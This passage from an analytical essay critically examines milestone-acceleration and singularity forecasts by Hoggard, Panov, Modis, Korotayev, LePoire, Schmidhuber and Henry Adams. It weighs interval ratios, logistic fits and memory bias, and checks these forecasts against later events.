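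Hoggard extends his curve by one step at each end and looks for a new way of passing on information near the predicted date. This search produced the matches at multicellular life and writing. The match for writing depends on counting only texts coherent enough to express what speech can, which puts the milestone at about 2600–2500 BCE, centuries after cuneiform began as bookkeeping. Schmidhuber's series places writing at 3080 BCE and Panov's at 4000–3000 BCE, so each author uses a date that suits his own series. Hoggard's date for language is harder to defend. He ties full language to the domestic dog, which makes it about 25,000 years old, while Miyagawa and colleagues put the capacity for language at 135,000 years or more.

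Feigenbaum's constant describes the spacing of splits along a scale of growth rates, but Hoggard applies it to spacing in time. He assumes that growth rates rise with complexity and that complexity rises with time. Even if the growth rate never stops rising, though, the time intervals can have a different ratio. For example, if the growth rate's distance from the accumulation point shrank with the square of the time left, the interval ratio would be the square root of 4.669, or about 2.2. Hoggard answers that a short enough piece of any curve looks straight. This is a fair point about the last few intervals, provided the curve isn't flat there, but his fit begins with an interval of about 200 million years. He also concedes that nobody has found this kind of period-doubling in a real ecosystem.

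Hoggard's formula implies that the accumulation point falls in 2000, though he names no calendar date for it. All the intervals the formula predicts after writing add up to 4,734 years, exactly the age it predicts for writing in 2000. This looks like a by-product of counting back from that year, and he doesn't present it as a forecast. He says that the milestones after writing are still under investigation. Taken literally, the formula puts the next three at about 1000, 1789 and 1955. Chinese movable type would roughly fit the first date, but Gutenberg's press would fit none of them.

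### Running the series backwards

A fixed ratio also predicts what came before the first milestone. The authors had less freedom there, because geology and astronomy limit the possible dates.

Panov mainly wanted to estimate how long chemistry took to produce life. His first interval, from the origin of life to the oxygen crisis, is 2.5 billion years. Multiplying by 2.67 gives 6.7 billion years for the chemical stage before it, and extending the fitted line gives 5.5 billion. But the Earth is only about 4.5 billion years old, and the evidence he cites leaves less than 0.2 billion years for that stage to have happened here. On his graph, this figure departs so sharply from the straight line that he calls the shape a "hockey stick".

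He kept the line and proposed that the chemical stage began about ten billion years ago on older planets, and that life or its ingredients later travelled to Earth. He points out that the disc of our galaxy formed at roughly that time. The idea isn't absurd, and he openly presents it as a hypothesis, but a simpler reading is that the ratio fails as soon as it is applied beyond the events used to estimate it.

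Hoggard's series has the same problem. It dates the first cells to 5.67 billion years ago, before the Earth existed, and he too suggests that they might have evolved in space. It also puts the Big Bang at nearly twice the accepted age of the universe. He says that the first few ratios in such a series often differ from 4.669, depending on the model. In the logistic map, though, even the earliest ratios are within about 5 per cent of that value. He leaves finding a better-fitting model to future research.

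### The ratio depends on how finely history is divided

The three ratios describe different sets of events, so they are not rival measurements. A short calculation shows why they can all seem to fit the same past.

Take the earlier halving series, with events in years 0, 400, 600, 700, 750, 775 and so on up to year 800. Now cross out every second event. The years left are 0, 600, 750 and so on, and the intervals are 600, 150 and 37.5 years. The ratio is now 4. Nothing about the underlying history has changed, and the three-date rule still gives the same end:

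750 + 150²/(600 − 150) = 800

Keeping only every third event would give a ratio of 8. In general, if the full list has a ratio of a, keeping every k-th event gives a ratio of aᵏ.

The same thing happens with Schmidhuber's table. Someone could write a history from the slots at 8200 BCE, 520 BCE, 1400, 1880 and 2000, which contain agriculture, classical Greece, printing in Europe, electricity and the Web. Someone else could use the slots at 3080 BCE, 760, 1720, 1960 and 2020, which include writing, Chinese printing, the steam engine and the computer. Both are reasonable outlines, and in both the intervals shrink by a factor of 4 and converge on 2040, yet they have no event in common.

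Measured this way, one of Panov's steps equals about 1.4 halvings and one of Hoggard's about 2.2. Coarser divisions give much larger numbers. In *Interpreting "big history" as complex adaptive system dynamics*, the phases of life, brains and technological civilisation begin about 5 billion, 5 million and 5,000 years ago, a ratio of 1,000 between successive dates, or about ten halvings. Hoggard published in a 2024 special issue of the Journal of Big History, whose editors compared his factor with one of about 15 from another contributor, Sergey Grinchenko. They concluded that the variety of factors showed a need for more precise criteria.

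A ratio could be informative if its author first defined a milestone, then found every event that met the definition, and only then looked at the dates. Hoggard's definition comes closest to this, because a new way of passing on information is a much narrower category than a major chapter in a history book. But he also plans to look for a definition of important events that "fits only the events within the cascade", and a definition made to fit the series can't be used to test it.

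Someone who expects history to converge could give up the fixed ratio and still defend the end date, which stayed at 800 in the example no matter how many events were dropped at regular steps. But of these three authors, only Panov estimated an end date from his list. Schmidhuber assumed 2040 from the start, and Hoggard's formula uses 2000 only as the year from which he counts.

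## The argument that the acceleration is real but levelling off

Theodore Modis, who collected most of the lists behind Kurzweil's charts, thinks the interval ratio has been falling instead of staying fixed. He thinks milestones came faster and faster for most of history, but the intervals have now almost stopped shrinking and will soon start to lengthen. If he is right, the baby-boom generation will have lived through more change than any generation before or after it.

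### How Modis made his lists

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, started with 20 milestones that he and some colleagues had brainstormed. A logistic curve fitted them, but critics objected that the choice might be biased, so he collected twelve lists from other people and added a new one of his own. He did this partly because he needed dates for the twentieth century. Of the other twelve lists, only Carl Sagan's covered it, and Sagan had compressed the history of the universe into a single calendar year, in which one second stands for about 475 years, too long to separate events within a century.

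The lists disagreed about both events and dates, so Modis merged them. He put all the dates on one timeline and sorted them into bins that get wider further back in time, choosing the widths so that each bin held one cluster. He used the peak of each cluster as the date of a canonical milestone. This gave him 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dates to 1995.

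Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the exercise for human history alone and got 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI. He kept three of the old lists: Sagan's, one by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, and his own, now credited jointly to him and Eric Schwartz, a professor of cognitive and neural systems. ChatGPT supplied another 25 milestones, which he checked and edited. He also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates. Four scientists, two of them laureates, looked at his list and suggested one or two additions each. He again sorted the resulting 128 events into bins that widen geometrically going back in time, each covering a fixed multiple of the time covered by the one after it. In a second version, he used only the 56 entries for events that came up at least twice.

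These sources are less varied than they look for the most recent milestones. Boyer's last dated event is from about 1900, and Sagan's calendar includes neither the Internet nor AI, so those two milestones must come from Modis and Schwartz, from ChatGPT, or from people commenting on Modis's list. ChatGPT was trained on existing writing about history, so its agreement with the other lists is weak confirmation. Modis (2006) acknowledged a similar problem in *The Singularity Myth*, writing that his own list and the one he had to date himself were both "heavily biased by the other twelve sets".

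### Turning intervals into complexity

Modis wants to know how much complexity each milestone added to the world. For example, did the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main animal groups appeared, add more than human speech? There is no accepted way to measure this, so Modis starts from a definition:

importance = complexity added × years until the next milestone

His reasoning is that a milestone matters more if it changes more, and also if the world it creates lasts longer before the next upheaval. He then makes the equal-importance assumption. The events at the very top of history are all so important, he argues, that the differences between them are small by comparison. If every milestone has an importance of 1, then

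complexity added = 1 / interval

This is the milestone rate under another name. Apart from the choice of events, the only information that goes into it is their dates.

In the list of 28 milestones reprinted in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, the Cambrian cluster comes 220 million years before the next milestone, while the cluster of nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor comes 45 years before the Internet. The definition therefore has the strange consequence that the twentieth-century cluster added about five million times as much complexity as the Cambrian one.

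A milestone's complexity also depends on when the next milestone occurs. Modis first forecast a gap of 38 years between the Internet and the next milestone, then shortened it to 28 when he decided that AI had arrived ten years early. He points out that this raised the complexity of the Internet milestone. Although nothing about the Internet had changed, its complexity rose by more than a third, from 1/38 to 1/28.

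### Why he expects a bell-shaped curve

Modis plots complexity against each milestone's number on the list (1, 2, 3 and so on) instead of its date, because recent milestones are too close together in time for an ordinary logistic or exponential curve to fit. He then compares an exponential with the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic curve.

His "exponential" is exponential in the number of milestones, not in years, so it is the familiar series in which intervals shrink by a fixed ratio and converge on a singularity date. In the 2002 fit, each interval was about 2.13 times as long as the next. The choice is therefore between a ratio that stays fixed and one that gradually falls below 1, after which the intervals lengthen.

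Modis prefers the bell curve because, as *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) argues, natural growth slows as it nears its ceiling. Its rate is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come. Kurzweil accepts this for single technologies but says that new ones take over as the old ones mature. Modis replies that a series of S-curves also tends to form one large S-curve. Italy's railways, for example, spread in three waves that together formed a single S-curve.

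His other reason comes from physics. A cup of coffee with cream is easy to describe when the cream sits on top, and again once the two have mixed completely. Complexity peaks in between, when the cream is swirling through the coffee. Modis thinks the human system may have reached this middle stage. But a cup of coffee left to itself is close to a closed system, whereas the Earth constantly receives energy from the Sun. Modis acknowledges that the world described by his milestones is an open system.

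Neither argument gives a date for the peak. Kurzweil agrees that growth must end eventually, but expects this to happen long after 2045. So the case for a peak in our time depends on how accurately an S-curve's ceiling can be estimated while growth is still under way, and Modis's record with such estimates is mixed.

Modis forecast AIDS deaths well. In the late 1980s many people feared that the disease would keep spreading exponentially in the United States. He fitted an S-curve to data up to 1988 and forecast that AIDS would level off at 2.3 per cent of all deaths. Data from the following decade matched the curve until deaths began to fall.

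Modis did much worse with the Internet. In the 2012 chapter he wrote that the share of people online had reached its ceiling of 72 per cent in the United States, would not rise much above 67 per cent in the European Union, and would level off at 33 per cent in the rest of the world. ITU's *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025) reports that about three-quarters of the world's people now use the Internet, a higher share than his ceiling for the United States. Modis had allowed for a new wave of growth after a lull of about ten years, but if another wave can always follow, the ceiling of the present one is of little use for forecasting the long run.

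### From the last five intervals to 2050

Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, prints dates for all 14 milestones. These are the last six, with the intervals they imply:

| Milestone | Date | Years to the next milestone | Years according to the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press, scientific method | 1513 | 287 | 318 |
| Industrial Revolution | 1800 | 103 | 149 |
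| Modern physics, electricity, cars, aeroplanes | 1903 | 46 | 74 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, the transistor | 1949 | 46 | 42 |
| Internet, genome sequencing | 1995 | 28 | 29 |
| AI, big data, social media | 2023 | | 27 |

The last column comes from putting Modis's constants into his formula for the bell:

complexity of milestone x = Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀)))(1 + e^(α(x − x₀)))]

Here x₀ is the position of the peak, α sets how steeply the curve rises and falls, and M sets its overall size. The best fit has x₀ = 13.71, α = 0.8119 and M = 0.1849, which puts the peak between milestone 13 (the Internet) and milestone 14 (AI).

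The AI milestone has no measured complexity yet, because nobody knows when the next milestone will come. Modis estimates it from the curve as 0.0363. Complexity is one divided by the interval to the next milestone, so that milestone should come after 1/0.0363, or about 28 years, around 2050. (The rounded constants above give 27 years.) The intervals then lengthen, with further milestones around 2085 and 2142. The version with all 128 events gives similar dates of 2052, 2092 and 2163.

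Modis suggests that the 2050 milestone could be a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. He expects it to add less complexity than AI but more than the cluster of nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor.

The curve peaks at Mα/4, or about 0.0375, which corresponds to an interval of 27 years between milestones. If the curve is right, no two milestones can be closer together than that, in the past or the future.

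### What the bend depends on

The wide bins for the distant past are an obvious weakness in the method, because they can produce shrinking intervals from a list with no acceleration. For example, if a list has one event every ten years for many centuries, the events in bins covering 50–100, 100–200, 200–400 and 400–800 years ago have average dates of 75, 150, 300 and 600 years ago. The intervals between these averages shrink from 300 to 150 to 75 years, even though the events are evenly spaced.

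Modis says that his choice of bins was "not arbitrary", because he had first plotted the dates on several ordinary graphs with bins of different sizes and could see the clusters there. If most authors pick the same few events, the bins only reflect their agreement. This is plausible for printing or the steam engine, but less so for the modern-physics cluster of the 2025 study, which has 19 events and groups the telephone with television, the First World War and globalisation. Someone else could easily split that cluster in two, which would put some of the shortest intervals on the list around 1900 instead of today.

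But widening bins can't explain why the curve levels off. Bins that widen by a constant factor tend to produce a constant ratio between successive intervals, which is the pattern Modis rejects. The evidence for levelling off has to come from the last few milestones.

Modis says that everything before the Renaissance follows a pure exponential and barely affects the fit. He regards this as a strength, because redating the first burial or the first rock art would not change the forecast. Forgotten events are also less of a concern, because he thinks people are unlikely to have forgotten a major milestone from the past 500 years. But it also means that the fitted curve, which has three adjustable constants, depends mainly on five intervals.

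Those intervals clearly shrink more slowly over time, though unevenly. The ratios of each interval to the next are 2.8, 2.2, 1.0 and 1.6. Two consecutive intervals lasted 46 years, and then the shrinking resumed. The latest interval is the shortest on the list, so the lengthening that Modis predicts has not yet begun.

The same table shows an earlier apparent levelling off that did not last. The two intervals before the Renaissance are 1,121 and 928 years, a ratio of only 1.2. The Industrial Revolution came 287 years after the Renaissance, but a forecaster with this list in 1513 could reasonably have concluded that change was levelling off and that the next milestone was about 900 years away.

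Modis noticed this stop-and-start pattern himself. In 2002 he drew seven small S-curves through his data by eye. In each, milestones crowded together and then came at a steady pace. On that reading, the steady pace of the twentieth century was the seventh plateau, and the first six all ended in renewed acceleration. He expects the seventh to end in a decline because he thinks the large curve has reached its midpoint, but the dispute is about where that midpoint lies.

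The statistics don't settle whether the logistic or the exponential curve is right. In 2002 Modis gave the logistic fit a confidence level of 70 per cent and the exponential 30 per cent. These are the chances of seeing at least this much scatter if the curve were true, not the odds that the curve is right, and 30 per cent is far too high to reject the exponential by the usual standards. The logistic did reduce the total misfit by more than a quarter with only one extra constant, which would normally be a good reason to prefer it. But the size of that improvement depends on the error assigned to each milestone, and those of the last hundred years had only one entry each, so Modis "arbitrarily" gave them the average error. In his 2006 review of Kurzweil's book, he wrote that there were "too many uncertainties involved to take these fits seriously".

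From fire to AI, each interval between milestones in the 2026 table is on average about 2.2 times as long as the next. If that ratio continued, the next milestone would come around 2036 and the series would end around 2046. Modis's bell-shaped curve puts the next milestone in 2050, after that series would have ended.

### How the forecasts have done

In 2002 Modis forecast that the next three intervals would be 38, 45 and 69 years. Counting from 2000, this put the milestones around 2038, 2083 and 2152. He later counted from 1995, the date of the Internet milestone, which moved them to about 2033, 2078 and 2146. The exponential gave intervals of 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years and so on, which add up to about 25 years. If it were right, infinitely many milestones should have arrived by about 2020, counting from 1995.

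Modis (2020) checked the results in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update under almost the same title. On the exponential curve, milestones should have occurred in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he had seen none. Two years later he counted five missing milestones.

His best evidence is that the intervals between milestones did not keep shrinking by a factor of 2.13 after 1995. The smartphone could arguably be the milestone of 2008, but nobody could plausibly find five events on the scale of the Internet between 2009 and 2021, let alone an infinite series of them. However, this rules out only a series with that ratio and starting point, and a series that restarts from AI in 2023 has not yet failed.

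The logistic forecast has been more accurate than the exponential one, though not especially accurate. Modis had suggested that the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with a human mission to Mars. In the 2025 paper, he declared that AI had arrived in 2023. By his own dating, the interval since the previous milestone was 28 years, so the logistic forecast was ten years too long and the exponential forecast about fifteen years too short.

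The new milestone also moved the peak. In 2002 the midpoint of the curve was at milestone 27.89, which Modis translated as 1990. In the latest fit it is 71 per cent of the way from the Internet to AI, which is 2015 by the same method. The peak moved forward by about 25 years between two papers published 23 years apart. Modis wrote in 2002 that the rate of change had just passed its maximum, but in 2025 he wrote that it was about to start falling. Such a shift is hard to avoid while the intervals are still shrinking, because each new shortest interval moves the fitted peak closer to the present.

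### Who decides that a milestone has happened

Modis alone decided that there was no milestone between 1995 and 2020 and that there was one in 2023. His standard for a milestone is a "break in historical perspective", and he dates each one by when society began to feel its effects. He applies the dating rule inconsistently, since he dates the cluster of nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor to 1949, four years before Watson and Crick described the structure of DNA.

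The AI milestone, labelled in full "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media", is harder to reconcile with his earlier verdict. Billions of people were already using social media when Modis reported that no milestone had occurred. He could have dated a social-media milestone to around 2010, which would have matched one of the milestones that the exponential predicted and he found missing. Modis says that people recognise most milestones at once and gives the Internet and AI as examples, but his own list shows that it can take a long time to decide which events count as milestones.

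AI's later achievements raise the same question. Modis could count discoveries made by AI systems as part of the AI milestone, just as he counts radio and the aeroplane as part of modern physics. His forecast for 2050 would then stand for now. Another list-maker could count machines that make major discoveries as a new milestone. Dating it to 2026 would make the interval after AI three years and AI's complexity about nine times the bell curve's highest value. The method has no rule for choosing between these readings, so the same events can either refute the forecast or leave it intact.

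### A turning point instead of an explosion

*Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev 2024) argues for levelling off without relying on Modis's bell curve. Korotayev accepts that the milestone rate followed a hyperbola for four billion years. He at first distrusted the lists of Modis and Panov because of many of their events and dates, but began to take them seriously when he fitted both and got almost the same curve, with singularity dates of 2029 and 2027. He reads the singularity date as a sign of acceleration giving way to slowdown, rather than of an explosion, and thinks the change began a few decades earlier.

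Korotayev bases this argument on an analogy with world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted population data to a hyperbola that becomes infinite in November 2026. Population growth began to fall below that curve in the early 1970s. Since the milestone curve has the same shape and becomes infinite at almost the same date, Korotayev infers that the acceleration in milestones has begun to level off too.

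The argument is right that any real hyperbolic trend must break before its singularity date, because nothing can happen infinitely often in a year. This one seems to have broken already. Korotayev's formula for Modis's 28 milestones gives a rate of 2.054/(2029 − t) per year, which adds up to between three and four milestones from 1995 to 2023, whereas Modis counts one.

The end of hyperbolic growth need not mean a slowdown, because the milestone rate could keep rising exponentially or stay at a high level. Population is only an analogy here, since the reasons people have fewer children don't obviously apply to inventions. As direct evidence, Korotayev cites many studies that report slower technical and economic growth in recent decades. Several are by Modis or by LePoire, another researcher who expects a turning point, so they are not independent support.

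LePoire, in *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, offers a formula for such a turning point. Let y be the fraction of the whole development that has already happened, and k a constant. Runaway growth, the case that Kurzweil worked through and rejected, follows dy/dt = ky². LePoire adds a brake that depends on how much remains:

dy/dt = k[y(1 − y)]²

When a tenth of the development is complete, growth under the second formula is only 19 per cent slower than under the first, so someone with rough data could easily mistake one for the other. At the halfway point, growth under the second formula is 75 per cent slower than under the first, but it has reached its own peak and declines from then on. This curve combines the near-hyperbolic past with a finite future. Modis's comparison of a bell curve with an exponential does not do this in calendar time.

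LePoire suggests that if the midpoint was in 2000, the twenty-first century might mirror the twentieth. Change would at first stay about as fast as people are used to, then gradually slow, so levelling off would not feel like stagnation. The slowdown would give societies more time to deal with problems such as pollution and inequality.

LePoire explains what slows the acceleration in *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, named after early nuclear experiments. Physicists moved two pieces of plutonium as close together as they dared, and some received lethal doses of radiation when a tool slipped. LePoire thinks that society is running a similar experiment by approaching the singularity date, and that nobody knows how close it can safely get.

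Two kinds of limit could stop the acceleration. One is a shortage of resources. A forest growing back after a fire becomes more complex until it runs short of a resource such as water, and then its complexity falls. LePoire argues that cheap fossil fuels may have prolonged the acceleration. The other limit is the problems that change itself creates. New technology makes existing skills obsolete and reaches the public before anyone has tested it on a large scale. Its benefits can also take time to appear. Personal computers, for example, took about ten years to raise workers' productivity.

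LePoire's most detailed example of a field that has already gone from accelerating to slowing down is fundamental physics. He grouped discoveries since the late sixteenth century by topic and found that each topic followed an S-curve. The topics together also formed an S-curve, with its midpoint in the 1920s, when relativity, quantum mechanics and nuclear physics were all developing. So a field can accelerate for three centuries and then slow down without coming to an end. His dates for the rest of the curve assume that the second half will mirror the first, and on that basis he expects string physics to be half complete around 2030.

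The example also shows why a slowdown in one field is weak evidence of a slowdown overall. Nuclear energy, the transistor, the Internet and AI all arrived after physics had passed its midpoint, and the shortest interval between events in human history on Modis's list falls among them.

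## The argument that the acceleration reflects what people remember

The intervals between milestones might seem to shrink only because the people who write the lists remember more recent events. We know far more about the last century than about the tenth, so a list of great events will tend to get crowded towards the end even if great events have always come at the same pace. Kurzweil and Modis both treat the shrinking intervals as real, though Kurzweil expects milestones to keep coming faster and Modis expects them to slow down.

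Schmidhuber raised this objection to his own list. He imagined a historian in 1525 looking back on printing, which he puts at about 1444, the European discovery of America 48 years later, and the Reformation 24 years after that. The second interval is half the first, so the three-date rule gives

1516 + 24²/(48 − 24) = 1540

This is the date Schmidhuber gives. His historian would have expected history to converge within fifteen years.

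The historian is imaginary, and Schmidhuber chose events whose intervals halve exactly. With printing at 1450 and the Reformation at its usual date of 1517, the rule gives 1554, which is still less than thirty years ahead. Later writers' treatment of the same events is more telling. Modis combines printing, the discovery of the New World, gunpowder and the experimental method into a single milestone, and Schmidhuber puts all three of the historian's events into one slot. The events are still remembered, but from five centuries away they look like parts of one event, so the intervals of 48 and 24 years between them disappear.

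Kurzweil's fifteen lists don't answer this objection because, as Schmidhuber points out, their authors are all contemporary and look back from the same point in time. He also acknowledged that, having been born in 1963, he very much wanted to see the end of the series, which a date of 2040 would just about allow.

### A list produced by memory alone

Schmidhuber suggests that people and their history books give equal space to each doubling of distance from the present. For example, the period between four and eight lifetimes ago would get as much space as the period between two and four lifetimes ago, although it is twice as long.

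Suppose a writer in 2000 follows this rule and keeps one event per doubling, at 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years earlier. The events date from 400, 1200, 1600, 1800 and 1900, so the intervals are 800, 400, 200 and 100 years. The three-date rule then puts the end of the series at 1900 + 100²/(200 − 100) = 2000. A writer in 1500 following the same rule would pick events from about 100 BCE, 700, 1100, 1300 and 1400, and that series would end in 1500.

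This works for any year of writing, W. If an event lies D years before W, the next lies D/2 years before it, and the remaining intervals add up to exactly the distance left:

(W − D) + D/2 + D/4 + D/8 + … = W

A writer who keeps m events per doubling gets an interval ratio equal to the m-th root of 2. As with Schmidhuber's slots, dividing history more finely changes the ratio but not the end date, which is still the year of writing.

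The true pace of change does not affect this list, as long as every period contains enough events to choose from. If 10 important things happen every century, the writer keeps one of 10 from the nineteenth century and one of 80 from the years 400 to 1200. If twice as many happened in the nineteenth century, the writer would keep one of 20, and the dates would look the same.

Forgetting could also be less rigid, with each event's chance of getting onto the list inversely proportional to its distance from the present. The milestone rate on the list is then the true rate multiplied by c/(W − t), where c is a constant. If the true rate is steady, this is a hyperbola with its singularity date in the year of writing. If the true rate has risen, the rate on the list rises faster than forgetting alone would make it, so this kind of list contains some information about the pace of history. We can't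 tell from a single list which kind of forgetting produced it.

Schmidhuber also considers a steeper decline in what people remember, in which the number of remembered events older than n years is proportional to 1/n. If the oldest event is 1,000 years old, for example, the next four are 500, 333, 250 and 200 years old. The intervals are 500, 167, 83 and 50 years, so the interval ratio falls from 3 to 2 to 1.7. Modis treats a falling ratio as evidence that change is levelling off, but here the ratio falls even though the true pace of change is constant.

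Selective memory is a separate problem from the log-log chart's built-in end point, which Kelly also noticed on The Technium. Replotting the data against calendar dates removes the end point but doesn't change which events the writer chose.

Published forecasts fit the memory hypothesis fairly well. Panov's 2005 paper gave a central date of 2004. Korotayev's fits to the lists of Modis and Panov, both from the early 2000s, gave 2029 and 2027, somewhat later than the hypothesis predicts. A small amendment would explain the delay. If people thin out their own generation's events less than older ones, so that forgetting depends on distance plus about 25 years, the singularity date moves to about 25 years after the year of writing. But each such amendment makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

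We would also see these dates if history really were converging on the 2020s. To separate the explanations, we need forecasts made at widely different times. If the dates come from memory, later writers should predict later ones, whereas a real singularity should give roughly the same date whenever the forecast was made.

### Modis and Facebook

Modis ended his 2012 chapter by playing devil's advocate against his own milestones. Someone had told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now would know what Facebook was, or even the Internet. He wrote that fewer events stick out in collective memory the further back we look, and that this alone "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones". He later recalled that the book's editor had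 objected vehemently to the passage.

In 2025 Modis reprinted this argument with a reply. He conceded that it contained some truth, but argued that a handful of events of the highest importance would probably still be remembered after 700,000 years. He also pointed out that the six milestones behind his forecast are all recent, dating from the Renaissance onwards.

He is probably right that nobody has forgotten a major event since 1450, but intervals also grow when writers merge events they remember. His Renaissance milestone covers about 160 years, from printing to Galileo's discoveries with the telescope in 1610, but he divides the 120 years from 1903 to 2023 into four milestones. A writer who divided the Renaissance as finely would get several milestones a few decades apart, as Schmidhuber's historian did.

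We can also check whether the six dates look like the product of memory. Starting from Modis's Renaissance date of 1513, which is 512 years before his 2025 paper, the distance halves at each step:

| Years before 2025 | Date by halving | Modis's milestone | His date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1513 | Renaissance (starting point) | 1513 |
| 256 | 1769 | Industrial Revolution | 1800 |
| 128 | 1897 | Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1903 |
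| 64 | 1961 | Nuclear energy, DNA, the transistor | 1949 |
| 32 | 1993 | Internet, genome sequencing | 1995 |
| 16 | 2009 | none | |
| 8 | 2017 | none | |
| 4 | 2021 | none | |
| 2 | 2023 | AI, big data, social media | 2023 |

The four milestones after the Renaissance fall within 31, 6, 12 and 2 years of the dates that Schmidhuber's rule gives. The rule then fails, because it predicts three more milestones between 2009 and 2021. It may fail there because list-makers need time to decide which recent events matter. Schmidhuber wrote in *2006* that the more recent an event is, the harder it is to judge its long-term significance. The woman who asked about Facebook might have put a milestone near 2009.

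His older list of 28 milestones follows the rule over a much longer period. From the Big Bang to the mid-twentieth century, each milestone is on average 2.1 times as far from 2000 as the next. Human memory can't explain the pattern in the early part of that list, but rocks and fossils also lose detail with age.

Restricting the forecast to the last 500 years does not answer the objection, because the dates in that period also match the pattern that memory would produce. The match does not prove that memory produced the dates, since a real convergence on the 2020s would look the same and Modis's widening bins bias any list toward this pattern.

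### A forecast from 1909

The American historian Henry Adams looked back at history from an earlier date, signing his essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" on 1 January 1909. It appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). Adams compared human thought to a substance that changes from ice to water to steam, and he looked for the dates when thought had changed form. He was confident about a change around 1600, when Galileo, Bacon and Descartes turned thought from religion to mechanics, and he suspected another around 1900, from mechanics to electricity.

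This gave him one measured interval, the 300 years of what he called the Mechanical Phase. He then assumed that each phase lasts for the square root of the number of years in the phase before it:

| Phase | Length | End |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 300² = 90,000 years | 1600 |
| Mechanical | 300 years | 1900 |
| Electric | √300, or about 17.5 years | 1917 |
| Ethereal | √17.5, or about 4 years | 1921 |

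Adams predicted that thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921, but he allowed that the Mechanical Phase might last another hundred years. That phase would then last 400 years, the next two would take 20 and about 4.5 years, and the end would come around 2025. He considered the difference negligible. It barely changes the length of the last phase, but it delays the end by about a century.

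The arithmetic has a basic flaw, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60, so in months the Electric Phase lasts five years and was over before Adams wrote. In centuries, it lasts until 2073. Even in years, the series has no singularity date. Repeated square roots approach 1, not 0, so the phases would continue indefinitely at about a year each. The series ends in 1921 only because Adams stopped after the fourth phase.

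Adams's essay is worthless as a forecast but useful as evidence about forecasters. In 1909, a convergence in the 2020s or 2030s should have looked more than a century away, but his main calculation put it twelve years away. He ranked the shock of radium with that of Galileo's discoveries, yet none of Modis's 14 milestones has radium in its name. He also imagined an ape of a hundred thousand years ago surveying the history of life, and remarked that the ape, like us, saw its own phase as "the last and briefest".

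One essay can't establish a pattern, especially when it also gives 2025 as an alternative. Hawkins, writing in 1983, put his end date 70 years ahead, much further than the memory hypothesis predicts.

### How people forget history

A cleaner test needs events that we know came at a steady pace. American presidents fit well, since elections take place every four years. The Psychonomic Society's *Teddy Who?* describes how the psychologist Henry Roediger and colleagues compared students' recall of the presidents in 1974, 1991 and 2009. All the students remembered Richard Nixon in 1974, about 60 per cent did in 1991, and 25 per cent did in 2009. The forgetting curve had the same shape each time, but it shifted with the date of the test.

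So forgetting can crowd the recent end of a list even when the events themselves have not sped up. But the students remembered the earliest presidents very well, and George Washington almost perfectly, so recall doesn't depend only on how recent a president was. The students also relied on memory, whereas people who compile milestones can look things up.

Whether there is a singularity date depends on the shape of the forgetting curve. The null model requires recall to be inversely proportional to an event's distance in time from the present. *Who remembers the Beatles?* describes studies of political leaders in the United States and China in which recall of the recent ones falls off in a straight line. Straight-line or exponential forgetting would make a list denser towards the present, but the milestone rate would stay finite, so there would be no singularity date. The shape is not settled,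 since researchers have fitted power laws, exponentials and other curves to collective memory, according to *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022).

Written history comes closer to Schmidhuber's rule. In *Analysing Timelines of National Histories across Wikipedia Editions*, Samoilenko, Lemmerich and colleagues (2017) collected about 17 million mentions of years between 1000 and 2016 from articles on the histories of 193 countries, in 30 languages. Between 60 and 80 per cent of the dates fall after 1800, in about a fifth of the years covered. Equal space for each doubling of distance into the past would put 66 per cent of the dates after 1800 if we start counting ten years back, and 78 per cent if we start one year back.

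That is good agreement, but it doesn't separate the effect of memory from other causes. Samoilenko and colleagues attribute part of the skew to their choice to study nation states. More may also have happened after 1800, to many more people, who left many more records.

When researchers ask people what mattered, the skew is even stronger. Liu and colleagues (2009) report that in samples from six Asian and six Western populations, more than two thirds of the events and people nominated as important in world history came from the past hundred years. Schmidhuber's rule would put only about half of a list going back 5,000 years in that period. But the nominations were overwhelmingly about politics and war, with Hitler and the Second World War the most frequent, so they are weak evidence of how people would choose inventions.

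A list-maker's age also biases the choice of events. *Things learned in early adulthood are remembered best* (Rubin, Rahhal and Poon, 1998) found that older adults tend to choose the most important world events from the years when they were between 10 and 30. For Schmidhuber those years were 1973 to 1993, which include the inventions in the last slot he filled, the first personal computers and the Web. A list-maker in their sixties with this bias would find fewer milestones in the last thirty years and could mistake the gap for a slowdown.

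### Why recent change measures faster

Objects in museums don't depend on anyone's memory, but measurements of them can also exaggerate how much faster change has become. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, collected 573 rates of change from the archaeological record, such as how quickly pots became thinner, arrowheads wider or houses longer. He calculated each rate as

ln(x₂/x₁) / Δt

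where x₁ and x₂ are the average sizes at two dates and Δt is the time between them. The shorter the time span, the faster the change appeared. Over one year, a typical object changed in size by 2.2 per cent. Over a thousand years it changed by about 42 per cent, far less than a thousand years of change at the one-year pace.

This happens partly because changes reverse. If pots get thicker for one century and thinner over the next, each century shows rapid change, but the two together may show none. Objects also have to remain usable, so their size can't keep growing or shrinking, while the time span that the change is divided by can increase without limit.

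In Perreault's data, rates of change measured over a time span ten times shorter are about four times higher. Archaeologists usually have to measure change in older periods over longer spans, so ancient change looks slower than recent change. Perreault concludes that this at least partly explains why the archaeological record seems to speed up towards the present.

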